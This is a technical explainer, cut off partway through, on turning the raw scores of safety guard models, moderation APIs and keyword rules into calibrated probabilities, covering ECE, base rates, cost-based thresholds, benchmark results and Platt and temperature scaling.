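# Calibrating safety classifier scores into comparable probabilities with past review labels

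## What is being calibrated, and why do the scores need a common scale?

Companies that run social platforms or AI assistants typically use several *detectors* to screen large volumes of text for material that breaks their rules. A detector is any source of a risk score, such as a *guard model* (a language model trained to judge whether a prompt or response is unsafe), an older classifier, an outside moderation service, or a list of banned phrases. Each detector gives an item a *score*, a raw number on whatever scale its makers chose, so a 0.9 from one detector may not mean the same thing as a 0.9 from another. Calibration puts the scores on one scale. Analysts take items that already have a *review label*, which is a human or model reviewer's verdict that the item is violating or not. They then calculate what fraction of the items with a given score were labeled violating, and use that fraction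 in place of the score.

### A running case

Consider an invented chat service with three detectors. Detector A is a guard model with scores from 0 to 1, and every message that scores 0.80 or more goes to a reviewer. Detector B is a second classifier whose scores run from about −5 to 5. The service logs them and does nothing else with them. A keyword rule either fires or does not. The service also draws one in every hundred of the messages that A did not flag, at random, and sends those to review too. Six rows of its log look like this, one message to a row:

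| Item | Score A | Score B | Keyword rule | Route to review | Review probability | Verdict | Reviewer | Policy version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 2.1 | fired | flag from A | 1.00 | violating | human | v3 |
| 2 | 0.91 | −1.4 | – | flag from A | 1.00 | harmless | model | v3 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 3.0 | – | none | 0.01 | – | – | v3 |
| 4 | 0.08 | −2.6 | – | random draw | 0.01 | harmless | human | v3 |
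| 5 | 0.15 | 1.7 | fired | random draw | 0.01 | violating | human | v4 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.3 | – | flag from A | 1.00 | harmless | model | v4 |

The review probability is the chance that the message would reach a reviewer, and a service that doesn't record it at the time may struggle to reconstruct it later. Item 3 has the highest B score in the table and a middling A score, but no reviewer opened it, so nobody knows whether it was a violation. Most verdicts in this log exist because A flagged something. Statisticians call such verdicts *selective labels*, and the bias they introduce needs separate treatment.

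### Calibration and discrimination

Let Y be 1 for a violation and 0 for a harmless item. A detector is *calibrated* if, for every score s,

P(Y = 1 | score = s) = s.

If the scores are calibrated, 30% of the messages that score 0.30 are violations. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives this definition and traces the idea to weather forecasting. It reprints a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts in the 40 to 49% group, or 53%, so those forecasts were a little low. Calibration is a property of the group, since none of the 15 forecasts was right or wrong on its own.

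Detector B's scores cannot satisfy the equation, because −1.4 is not a probability. Detector B needs a *calibration map*, a function fitted on labelled items that turns a score into a probability. Detector A probably needs one too. Its scores lie between 0 and 1, but they may not match observed frequencies.

*Discrimination* is something else: how well a score ranks violations above harmless items, whatever its scale. Two lines show the difference.

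- Two violations score 0.9 and 0.8 and two harmless items score 0.7 and 0.6. The ranking is perfect, but the average score is 0.75 and only half the items are violations.
- Every item scores 0.02, in traffic where 2% of items are violations. The detector is calibrated and cannot tell any item from any other.

*Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* compares five models that predict deep vein thrombosis. The models had nearly the same discrimination, with a chance between 0.81 and 0.84 that a patient with a clot scored higher than a patient without one. But over parts of the range, one model overestimated the risk and another underestimated it.

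The *base rate* is the share of violations in the population that the probability is about, and its effect on that probability can outweigh the detector's accuracy. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares detecting rare crises to testing for a disease that one person in 10,000 has, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose a detector flags 99% of violations and 1% of harmless items. On a test set where half the items are violations, 99% of its flags are correct. In traffic with one violation per 10,000 items, a million items contain 100 violations. The detector flags 99 of them along with 9,999 harmless items, so about 1% of its flags are correct.

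*Log-odds* make the same calculation easier. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at p = 0.5, about −2.9 at 0.05 and about −9.2 at one in 10,000. A flag from this detector adds ln(0.99 / 0.01), or about 4.6, to the log-odds, whatever the base rate. A flagged item has log-odds of 0 + 4.6 = 4.6 in the balanced test set, which is a probability of 99%, and −9.2 + 4.6 = −4.6 in the live traffic, which is a probability of 1%.

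To put a number on miscalibration, researchers mostly use the *expected calibration error* (ECE). They sort items into bins by score, take the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the observed share of violations, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) · | observed shareₘ − average scoreₘ |

Here nₘ is the number of items in bin m and N is the total number of items. In an example with 1,000 messages, the low bin holds 900 with an average score of 0.05, and 18 of them (2%) are violations. The high bin holds the other 100 with an average score of 0.90, and 60 of them (60%) are violations. The gaps are 0.03 and 0.30, so the ECE is 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.057. The ECE is this low even though scores in the high bin, where the service is most likely to act, are 30 points too high, because most messages are harmless and fall in the low bin.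 The detector that gives everything a score of 0.02 would have an ECE of zero.

Many papers on guard models use the name ECE for what Silva Filho and colleagues call confidence-ECE, which compares the probability of whichever label the model chose with how often that label was correct. This measure can be zero even when the predicted probabilities of a violation are wrong. Suppose a detector scores half the items 0.1 and half 0.9, and 20% of the first group and 100% of the second are violations. The detector understates the risk by ten percentage points in both groups. But its confidence in the chosen label is 0.9 for every item, and that label is correct for 80% of the first group and 100% of the second, or 90% overall, so confidence-ECE is zero.

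*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) uses the confidence version on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks. Of the five general-purpose language models in the main ranking, OLMo-2-7B has the lowest calibration error, 0.127, but it misses 54% of the harmful items. Dividing each model's log-odds by a single fitted constant cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any label or the order of the items by confidence. A team choosing between detectors should look at discrimination first, because a calibration map can usually correct the scale afterwards but can't correct the ranking if it preserves the order of the scores.

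### What the common scale buys

Guard models act as routers, in the description of Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UniGuard*: the system blocks some items, passes others and defers the rest to people. With calibrated probabilities, the service can work out where to block from costs alone. The principle, which Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out, is to take whichever action has the lower expected cost. Let a message have probability p of being a violation. Blocking it does damage only if it is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). Letting it through does damage only if it is a violation, so the expected cost is p × C(miss). Blocking is the cheaper choice when

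(1 − p) × C(false alarm) ≤ p × C(miss),

which rearranges to

p ≥ C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss)).

If a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a miss has a loss of 19, the threshold for flagging is 1/20, or 0.05. At that probability, flagging and not flagging both have an expected loss of 0.95. Only the ratio of the losses matters, so losses of 10 and 190 give the same threshold.

The service will block messages that are 94% likely to be harmless, which can look harsh. Elkan gives the parallel of a bank that rationally refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate. Anyone who finds this unacceptable probably does not believe that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and should change the costs. The costs must also be measured from a common baseline, so the cost of a false alarm is how much worse it is to block a harmless message than to let it through.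 Elkan shows that the cost table published with a well-known German credit dataset breaks this rule.

None of this works on raw scores, which *To do or not to do* (2021) describes as numbers that "merely allow ranking". Suppose that only one in 400 of the messages that detector A scores at 0.05 is a violation. If a service sets its blocking threshold at a raw 0.05, it blocks 399 harmless messages for each violation among messages with that score, although its costs justify blocking only 19. It could instead search the labelled data for the cut-off on A's raw scale that minimizes its costs, which works well for one detector with stable costs. But Silva Filho and colleagues point out that the search must be repeated whenever the costs or the base rate change. A service with three detectors would have to repeat it for each one.

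When one detector feeds a review queue, its scores only need to rank messages well. If reviewers have time for 500 messages and take A's top 500, any rescaling that keeps A's order gives them the same 500. Once B's messages join the queue, the two detectors' scores also need to be comparable. Suppose reviewers can take 100 more messages, and the queue holds 100 with A scores around 0.7, of which 10% are violations, and 100 with B scores around 0.6, of which 40% are. Sorting by raw score puts A's messages first and finds 10 violations instead of 40, even if each detector ranks its own messages perfectly. The keyword rule distorts the queue even more. It is coded as 1 when it fires, so its hits outrank nearly everything from A, even if only one in twenty is a violation. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta, whose queue mixes learned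 models with simple text-matching rules, rescales each detector's scores before merging them.

The sum of calibrated probabilities over a set of messages is also the expected number of violations in it. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, warn against summing raw scores as if they were probabilities. In the ECE example, the scores of the 1,000 messages sum to 135, but the messages contain 78 violations.

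Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, base a review policy with two thresholds on such sums. The system passes everything below the lower threshold, blocks everything above the upper one, and sends the rest to people. The expected number of misses is the sum of p over the passed items, the expected number of false alarms is the sum of 1 − p over the blocked items, and the workload is the number of items sent to people. If the chat service passes 200,000 unreviewed messages with an average probability of 0.001, it should expect about 200 violations among them.

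Muric and Minton assume that reviewers never err, which is optimistic. Under that assumption, a review is most valuable at p = 0.5 if wrongly blocking a message and wrongly passing one are equally bad. If wrongly passing a message is 19 times as bad, the peak moves to p = 0.05, where the better of the two automatic actions has its highest expected loss. So if the system automatically blocks or passes every message that people don't review, the most valuable messages to review are those near the blocking threshold, and the system can block the riskiest ones without review.

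### Event, population and unit

Two calibrated probabilities may not be comparable, because they may refer to different things. Each needs a stated event, population and unit.

The event whose probability is being estimated is a violation of a particular policy. Calling it "unsafe" is too ambiguous because guard models and datasets follow different policies, as *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) points out. Qwen3Guard has a middle category, "controversial", which its strict mode counts as unsafe and its loose mode counts as safe. On prompts from the ToxicChat benchmark, the mid-sized model's F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms, out of 100) is 69.5 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On the Aegis benchmark, it is 90.8 in strict mode and 76.3 in loose mode. The scores differ because each mode's definition of "unsafe" fits one benchmark better than the other.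 *Digital Guardians* (2025), which tests GPT-4 and two commercial moderation services on German newspaper comments, also lists differing definitions of hate speech among its limitations.

Review labels solve much of this problem. If the chat service fits both A and B to verdicts under policy v4, both will estimate the probability of a v4 violation, even if B's makers trained it to find insults. B may still be poor at separating violations from non-violations. However, reviewers judged items 1 to 4 in the log under v3, so a map fitted to all the verdicts at once would give probabilities for a blend of the two policies.

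The base rate depends on which population of messages is used. Hu's benchmark is about half harmful by design, so a probability fitted there applies to a population in which about half the messages are violations. Real platforms have different base rates, which also vary between platforms. Wu and Resnick estimated the share of toxic comments on news topics in 2022 at 12.93% on YouTube, 9.39% on Twitter/X and 7.75% on Reddit. The chat service could use either all messages or only those A flagged. Saying that 30% of flagged messages with a given B score are violations is different from saying the same of all messages with that score, and the log has far more verdicts on flagged messages.

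The unit is whatever gets a single probability, such as a message, a conversation or an account. OpenAI estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages and among 0.07% of users active in a given week, a sevenfold difference for the same event. Its figures on suicide, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, are harder to compare because the user figure counts explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and ideation.

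A probability for one unit, such as a message, can't simply be converted into a probability for another, such as a conversation. In a conversation of 50 messages that each have a 0.1% chance of being a violation, the chance of at least one violation is about 4.9% if violations are independent, but 0.1% if either all the messages are violations or none are. Sometimes no single message is the violation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look ordinary alone but mean something different after earlier signs of distress, sometimes in a separate conversation.

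Detectors also transfer poorly between units. Pham and colleagues tested guard models on records of AI agents at work and on inputs that came with their own written policy. Many of the models had not been trained on these formats, and every public guard model they tested had a confidence-ECE above 30 points on at least one unfamiliar format. The chat service's log has one verdict per message, so the service will need reviewers to judge some accounts if it wants to suspend accounts based on a probability.

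## What do raw safety scores mean, and how far are they from probabilities?

Review verdicts define the event that a calibrated probability refers to, but raw scores from different detectors measure different things. A raw score may be the probability that a model will write a certain word, the output of a small classifier, the confidence a model stated when asked, a grade for the content's severity, or a record that a rule fired. A log can store all five as numbers between 0 and 1.

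### Token probabilities

A guard model usually gives its verdict as a word. Language models write one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one they compute a *logit* for every token they know, which is higher for likelier tokens. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, turn the logits z of the two verdict tokens into a score by renormalizing them:

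P(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

If the logits are 2 for "unsafe" and −1 for "safe", the score is 7.39 / (7.39 + 0.37) = 0.95. The log-odds of the score are the difference between the logits, which is 3 here.

The formula leaves out every token except "safe" and "unsafe". A model that gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.2%, "safe" 0.1% and other words the remaining 99.7% gets a score of 0.67, the same as a model that splits 67% to 33% between the two verdicts. The score is the probability that the model writes "unsafe", given that it writes one of the two verdicts. Training may or may not have made that probability match the frequency of violations on data like the deployer's.

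Blank messages show how loosely raw scores can track the probability of harm. When Liu and colleagues gave the guard models a single space to judge, WildGuard assigned "safe" a probability of 99.5%, while the stricter version of Aegis-Guard assigned it 29.4%, which is a risk score of about 0.71. They also tested Llama-Guard3 on blank responses to real prompts. Its average probability of "safe" was 62.9% when the prompt was safe and 16.4% when the prompt was unsafe, so a service that uses its score to measure the risk of a response is also partly measuring the risk of the prompt.

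A guard model's score can also jump partway through a prompt. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) revealed test prompts to guard models a tenth at a time. Many models' scores went from low to near certainty as soon as a suspicious fragment appeared, even in harmless prompts. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that scores also vary across paraphrases, more so in smaller models. A calibration map can correct the average effect of such swings, but it can't identify which messages scored too high or too low because of their wording.

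Lek and colleagues built LLaDA-Guard, which estimates how probable the text is if the label is "unsafe" and how probable it is if the label is "safe". It uses the difference between the two log-probabilities as the log-odds of a violation. This assumes that half of all items are unsafe, so the resulting probability is too high when violations are rarer than that, even if both estimates are perfect.

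### Classification heads and probes

Some detectors produce a score without writing any text. They use a *classification head*, a small layer that turns the model's internal numerical representation of a text into a single score. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) describes a head that compares this representation with two learned "safe" reference points and four "harmful" ones. The difference in similarity gives log-odds between −10 and 10, which the guard converts to a probability. Its ECE was 0.043, which fell to 0.015 after Na rescaled the log-odds by one fitted constant.

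Na compared it with a guard that writes out its reasoning before the verdict. That guard gave 99.8% of items a score of 0 or 1, presumably because the verdict is almost fully determined once the reasoning is written. With a threshold strict enough to allow only 1% false alarms, it kept about a tenth of its recall (the share of violations it catches). No calibration map can help much here, since a map must give every item with a score of 1 the same probability. Reasoning doesn't always have this effect, though. Hu read the verdict probability of a reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B after the reasoning and found an ECE of 0.109, against 0.368 for the ordinary version.

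A *probe* is a simple classifier that engineers fit to the internal representations of a model that is already running. Na fitted a single weighted sum, which is close to a probe, to the reasoning guard's representation at the point of its verdict. A harmful item got a higher value than a harmless one about 91% of the time for text and 75% for images. Such a sum has no natural scale. Detector B in the chat service, which gives scores from −5 to 5, could be a probe or a head. Treating its score of 3.0 as log-odds would give 0.95, but this only converts the score to a number between 0 and 1.

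### Verbalized confidence

Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. Hu had models state their confidence from 1 to 10. This was the only measure available for gpt-5.4-mini, because OpenAI's interface does not provide that model's token probabilities. For all six general-purpose models with both measures, stated confidence had a lower ECE than token probabilities.

However, for all six models, they were worse than token probabilities at separating correct verdicts from mistakes. They also take only ten possible values, which produces many ties that a calibration map cannot break. A service that can log token probabilities should therefore prefer them and correct their scale afterwards.

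### Severity grades

Cloud providers often report how severe the content is rather than how likely it is to be a violation. AWS's *Score definitions* describes a severity score that runs from 0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.2. AWS states that this score is a property of the content and does not express the model's certainty. In the same interface, however, the score for personal data is a confidence score. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes filters that sort content by confidence into four levels from "none" to "high", where "high" means that the content is likely to be harmful. So "hate: 0.8" in the first system measures severity, while "hate: high" in the second measures confidence.

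Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* reports both probability and severity, and its sample response gives dangerous content a probability score of 0.95 and a severity score of 0.43. The programming interface it describes uses both scores by default to decide what to block, while the web console and the separate Gemini API for developers use only the probability. Google's *Safety settings* explains that "The robot punched me" may be more likely to count as unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although the second sentence describes something more severe.

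Microsoft grades only severity. Its *Harm categories in Azure AI Content Safety* describes a scale from 0 to 7 for how serious the consequences of showing the content would be, which customers can reduce to 0, 2, 4 and 6. Its newer Foundry documentation has four levels, from "safe" to "high". The names of the settings can also mislead. A "low" setting at AWS blocks only content classified as harmful with high confidence, while a "low" threshold in Foundry flags everything from low severity upwards, although Microsoft labels it the least restrictive setting in its table.

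A calibration map can still turn a severity grade into a probability. If a forum bans all insults, perhaps 90% of posts with an insult severity of 0.2 are violations, so 0.2 maps to 0.90. A forum that tolerates mild insults might map 0.2 to 0.05. AWS's six grades can produce at most six different probabilities. The grade remains useful after mapping because missing a severe violation does more harm. In the blocking rule, the mapped value is p, and the grade helps set C(miss).

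### Scores that providers call probabilities

OpenAI has gone furthest in describing its scores as probabilities. In *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), it said its newly calibrated scores better represent the probability that content violates "the relevant policies" and would be much more consistent across future models. In its current guide, OpenAI more cautiously defines a score as the model's confidence that the input contains content in a category, and warns that policies built on the scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the model.

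There is no public evidence that OpenAI's moderation scores are calibrated. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (OpenAI, June 2026) reports only AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, for 13 categories. Precision is the share of flagged items that are violations, and AUPRC averages it over every level of recall. The results range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. AUPRC depends only on how the scores rank the items, so halving every score would leave all 13 results unchanged. Even well-calibrated scores would give only the probability that an item violates OpenAI's policies, based on a mix of content that OpenAI chose. A deployer should treat them as raw scores until its own review verdicts show otherwise.

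Seven of this service's 13 categories, including hate and harassment, apply only to text. If an image is sent without text, the service returns a score of 0 for those categories. A calibration map fitted to these zeros would rank unassessed images as the safest items in the data, so the zeros should be recorded as missing values.

Perspective API, a toxicity scorer from Google's Jigsaw unit, defines its score as the probability that a reader would perceive a comment as toxic, so a score of 0.8 means that eight in ten readers would see it that way. This is a probability of how readers perceive a comment, not of whether it violates a policy. The scale also shifts with language. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2025) found that moderation based on the scores would catch four times as many tweets in German as in English translation. The scale has also shifted over time. A summary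 from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that one toxicity measure for GPT-3 fell from 0.75 to 0.62 only because researchers used a later version of the scorer. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service ends after December 31, 2026, so platforms that fitted calibration maps to its scores will have to fit new ones for another detector.

### Rule hits

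A keyword rule has two possible outputs, so its calibration map has two values. Suppose a rule fires on 1,000 of 100,000 messages. If 50 of those messages and 350 of the other 99,000 are violations, a hit means a 5% probability of a violation, and no hit means 0.35%. The second value is easy to forget because systems tend to record only hits, and some record even less. For example, when a blocklist stops a prompt, the Gemini API returns an error code to the developer but no score.

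### How far off are guard models?

Liu and colleagues ran the first broad test, with nine open guard models and 12 public benchmarks. Like Hu, Na and Lek and colleagues, they report confidence-ECE. WildGuard had the lowest average confidence-ECE for prompts, at 0.144 (14.4 percentage points), and MD-Judge had the lowest for responses, at 0.114. The guards were mostly overconfident, and Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with a confidence above 90%.

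A guard's ECE on a particular set of prompts can differ greatly from its average. WildGuard's ECE was 0.044 on one set and 0.338 on another, and Llama-Guard's ranged from 0.090 to 0.681. On prompts that used jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safety training), WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8 out of 100 but an ECE of 0.349. The guards' scores for the responses to these prompts were generally more reliable, but their reliability depended on which chatbot had written the response. WildGuard's ECE was 0.092 for responses from Qwen and 0.373 for responses from Koala. A service that replaces its chatbot may therefore need to refit the map from its guard's scores to probabilities, even if the guard hasn't changed.

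Newer guards are somewhat better calibrated. Lek and colleagues report an average ECE of 0.0875 for LLaDA-Guard and 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard. Their results also include an extreme case of a model that ranked responses well but whose scores were badly scaled. On SafeRLHF, a benchmark of chatbot responses, the smallest ShieldGemma model had an AUPRC of 90.9 out of 100 but an F1 score of 26.2, because the usual cut-off of 0.5 was wrong for its scores.

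### Three quick corrections

Liu and colleagues also tried three ways to correct the scores without retraining the guards. All three need token probabilities, so they can't be used with most closed services.

*Temperature scaling* divides the logits, and therefore the log-odds, by a constant T. With T = 3, log-odds of 6 (a probability of 99.8%) become 2 (88%). A score of 0.5 stays at 0.5, so no verdict changes. Choosing T requires labelled data. Liu and colleagues fitted it on one benchmark, XSTest, and used the same value for all the other benchmarks.

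*Contextual calibration* needs no labels. It assumes that an unbiased classifier would give a blank message equal probabilities of being safe and unsafe. The method divides each verdict's probability by the probability of that verdict for a blank message, then rescales the two results to add up to 1. For example, Llama-Guard3 gives a blank message (a single space) a 9.5% probability of being unsafe. If another message has a raw score of 0.30, its corrected odds of being unsafe are (0.30 / 0.095) to (0.70 / 0.905), or about 4 to 1, and its new score is 0.80.

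*Batch calibration* replaces the blank message with a batch of real, unlabelled ones and divides each verdict's probability by its average over the batch.

The table gives the average ECE for some of the guards.

| Guard model | Task | Uncorrected | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | prompts | 0.285 | 0.263 | 0.258 | 0.291 |
| Llama-Guard3 | prompts | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 0.213 |
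| WildGuard | prompts | 0.144 | 0.140 | 0.241 | 0.213 |
| Llama-Guard | responses | 0.227 | 0.194 | 0.191 | 0.205 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | responses | 0.178 | 0.146 | 0.265 | 0.190 |
| MD-Judge | responses | 0.114 | 0.145 | 0.333 | 0.146 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that contextual calibration works best for prompts and temperature scaling for responses. The gains are small, though, and both label-free methods can fail. For example, WildGuard gives a blank message only a 0.5% probability of being unsafe, so contextual calibration turns a score of 0.01 into 0.67. This lowered the ECE almost to zero on two benchmarks that contain only harmful prompts, but raised it from 0.338 to 0.587 on OpenAI's moderation dataset, which contains many harmless texts.

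Batch calibration fails in the opposite way, by pulling scores towards an even split between safe and unsafe, whatever the true split is. On one of the all-harmful benchmarks, it raised WildGuard's ECE from 0.063 to 0.306. It would suit live traffic just as badly, because violations there are rare. If a calibrated detector's scores average 0.02, batch calibration turns a correct score of 0.02 into 0.50. These methods make sense for a team with no labels, but a service with a log of review verdicts has little reason to use them.

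### Safety-Flag

Hu's benchmark tests general-purpose models and dedicated guard models on the same items, about 200 from each of seven datasets: BeaverTails, XSTest, Ethics, WildGuard, Aegis, ToxiChat and ToxiGen. The items include harmful chatbot answers, harmless prompts that sound dangerous, immoral acts, jailbreaks and veiled prejudice. The general-purpose models answer (A) to flag an item or (B) to leave it, and Hu rescales the probabilities of the two letters to sum to 1.

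| Model | Accuracy | False alarms | Misses | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated confidence | Fitted T | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 83% | 27% | 8% | 0.168 | 0.105 | 6.2 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80% | 15% | 26% | 0.195 | 0.086 | 8.1 | 0.051 |
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 40% | 10% | 0.197 | 0.166 | 5.7 | 0.035 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 68% | 10% | 54% | 0.127 | 0.040 | 2.7 | 0.048 |
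| Llama-3.1-8B | 54% | 85% | 8% | 0.368 | 0.189 | 9.0 | 0.118 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (unranked) | 86% | 19% | 9% | 0.126 | 0.088 | 5.9 | 0.038 |

Hu leaves the largest model out of the ranking because it ran at a different numerical precision on some datasets.

The fitted temperatures range from 2.7 to 9.0, so the raw scores are severely overconfident. At T = 9.0, a Llama score of 99% becomes 62%. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE far more in Hu's tests than in those by Liu and colleagues. Hu fitted each temperature on half of the pooled items and tested it on the other half, whereas Liu and colleagues fitted theirs on one benchmark and applied them to the others. That probably explains much of the difference, although the models differ too. If so, a few hundred labels from the population the classifier will score are more useful than a correction fitted on other data.

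Llama's ECE is still 0.118 after temperature scaling. It flags 85% of harmless items, and temperature scaling can't move a score across 0.5. Correcting this also requires an offset, which Platt scaling adds.

OLMo has a low ECE despite its 54% miss rate, mainly because its confidence is modest. An overconfident model's average confidence is roughly its accuracy plus its ECE. This sum is about 80% for OLMo and more than 99% for Gemma, which is right much more often but whose confidence is almost always near 100%.

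Errors in opposite directions also cancel out when harmful and harmless items are pooled. Hu calculates OLMo's ECE separately for harmful items (0.310) and harmless items (0.063). OLMo classified 46% of the harmful items correctly, so its average confidence on them was probably about 77%. It classified 90% of the harmless items correctly, and its confidence on those seems to have been slightly too low, at about 84%. Pooling the two halves leaves a gap of about 12 points between average confidence and accuracy, close to the published overall ECE of 0.127.

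The miss rate also depends on the cut-off, which here is 0.5. A detector that gives a score of 0.40 to 1,000 items, 400 of them harmful, is perfectly calibrated on those items but misses all 400 harmful ones. A service that blocks at 0.05 would catch all 400 but would also block the 600 harmless items. OLMo's more serious problem is its ranking. When Hu kept only the half of the items on which each model was most confident, OLMo was still wrong about 25% of them, and Gemma about 8%. Temperature scaling doesn't change those figures.

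Hu also tested four dedicated guards, leaving out the Ethics dataset because the guards aren't meant to make moral judgments. Their ECE ranged from 0.076 for Aegis to 0.178 for ShieldGemma, compared with an average of 0.205 for the general-purpose models. They raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose average, but ShieldGemma missed 50% of harmful items and Llama Guard 3 missed 35%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of its misses are low scores for harms outside that policy. Some of the good results are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the training data of WildGuard and Aegis overlaps with the datasets of the same names.

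Scores also depend on the prompt. When Hu swapped the answer letters, so that (A) meant "leave it", the share of immoral acts in the Ethics dataset that OLMo missed fell from 80% to 2%, while its false alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%. A calibration map for a general-purpose model is therefore valid only for the exact prompt it was fitted on, and a team that edits the prompt needs a new map.

### What benchmarks leave out

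About half of the items in Safety-Flag are harmful, and the ECE depends on that share. If only 1% were harmful, each model's ECE would be close to its value on harmless items alone. Llama's would double to about 0.73 and OLMo's would halve to about 0.06. Even these figures may not hold for ordinary traffic, which the harmless items don't resemble because some of the datasets include harmless texts chosen to fool detectors. The tests by Liu and colleagues have a similar problem, since the share of harmful items varies between benchmarks and reaches 100% in some.

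The labels come from the makers of the datasets, who followed seven different policies. Hu had two language models relabel 150 items and measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Overall, the two models' agreement with the benchmark's labels was high, at 0.89 and 0.87. On the 25 items from Aegis, they agreed with each other at 0.91 but with the labels at only 0.68 and 0.61. This is weak evidence because there are so few items, but some of the calibration error measured on Aegis may come from disagreement about what counts as unsafe.

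A deployer's reviewers apply yet another policy to different messages, often in other languages and in conversations with many turns, while Safety-Flag has only single-turn items in English. The chat service needs to know what share of the messages with an A score of, say, 0.95 or more its reviewers marked as violating under policy v4. It can calculate this from its log because reviewers see every message that A flags. For messages that A does not flag, it has only the reviewers' verdicts on its random sample.

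## How do Platt scaling, isotonic regression and the other methods work?

We assume for now that every review label is correct and that the reviewed items are a random sample of the traffic. Neither is true of the chat service's log, but the assumptions make the methods easier to follow. Each method takes pairs of scores and labels and produces a calibration map. The methods differ mainly in how flexible the map is. A map with one or two adjustable numbers can take only certain shapes but needs few labels, while a map that can take almost any rising shape needs many more because it also fits random variation in the sample.

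### Platt scaling

Platt (1999) wanted probabilities from support vector machines, a type of classifier whose raw output is an unbounded number. The method passes the score s through an S-shaped curve with a slope a and an intercept b:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b)))

The log-odds of a violation are then a·s + b, a straight line in the score s. Fitting finds the a and b that minimise the *log-loss* on the labelled items. If p is the mapped probability of a violation, the log-loss is −ln(p) for a violation and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless item. A violation therefore has a loss of 0.11 if p was 0.9 and 4.6 if p was 0.01. This is ordinary logistic regression with the score as its only input, and any statistics package can run it.

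The straight line has a justification. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beyond sigmoids*, show that it is exactly right if the scores of violations and of harmless items both follow normal distributions with the same variance. The slope is then the distance between the two means divided by the variance. Suppose detector B's scores average 2 for violations and −1 for harmless messages, with a variance of 2 in both groups. The slope is 3/2 = 1.5, and a score of 0.5, halfway between the means, is equally likely in either group. If 2% of messages are violations, the base rate adds ln(0.02 / 0.98) = −3.89 to the log-odds, so

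log-odds = 1.5 × (s − 0.5) − 3.89 = 1.5s − 4.64.

Item 3 in the log has a B score of 3.0, log-odds of −0.14 and a probability of 46%. Treating the score itself as log-odds gave a probability of 95%.

With few violations, the fit can become too confident. If every violation in the sample happens to score above every harmless item, a steeper curve always has a lower log-loss, and the best slope is infinite. Platt's remedy is to replace the labels 1 and 0 with slightly softer targets:

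- for violations, (N₊ + 1) / (N₊ + 2)
- for harmless items, 1 / (N₋ + 2)

Here N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of violations and harmless items. With 20 violations and 980 harmless items, the targets are 21/22 = 0.955 and 1/982 = 0.001. The target for violations moves further from its label because 20 examples are weaker evidence than 980. The average target is still close to the average label, since the targets add up to 20.09 and the labels add up to 20. *Probability Calibration Trees* explains that the formulas come from Bayes' rule with a uniform prior over the labels, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary item of each kind to each group.

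Platt scaling often goes wrong because of the scale of its input. Many people would fit the curve directly to detector A's scores, which are already between 0 and 1. Kull and colleagues point out that this can spoil calibrated scores, because an S-shaped curve in p never matches the diagonal, which leaves every score unchanged. For example, the curve with a = 4 and b = −2 has the same value and slope as the diagonal at 0.5, but it turns a correct score of 0.01 into 0.12. Converting A's scores to log-odds first solves this, because a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 then leave every score unchanged.

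Even on the log-odds scale, the line may be the wrong shape. If the share of violations levels off at 60% among A's highest scores, perhaps because A gives news reports the same high scores as threats, a rising line will still map scores close to 1 to probabilities close to 1.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, which the previous section met as a quick correction, is Platt scaling on log-odds without the intercept:

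log-odds of p = (log-odds of s) / T

The program again chooses the temperature, T, by minimizing log-loss. A temperature above 1 moves scores toward 0.5, and one below 1 moves them away from it. A score of exactly 0.5 doesn't change.

This makes the method unsuitable for correcting a base rate. Suppose a guard model is perfectly calibrated on a test set where half the items are violations, and the service then uses it on traffic where 2% are. If violations and harmless items otherwise look the same as before, every score's log-odds should fall by 3.89:

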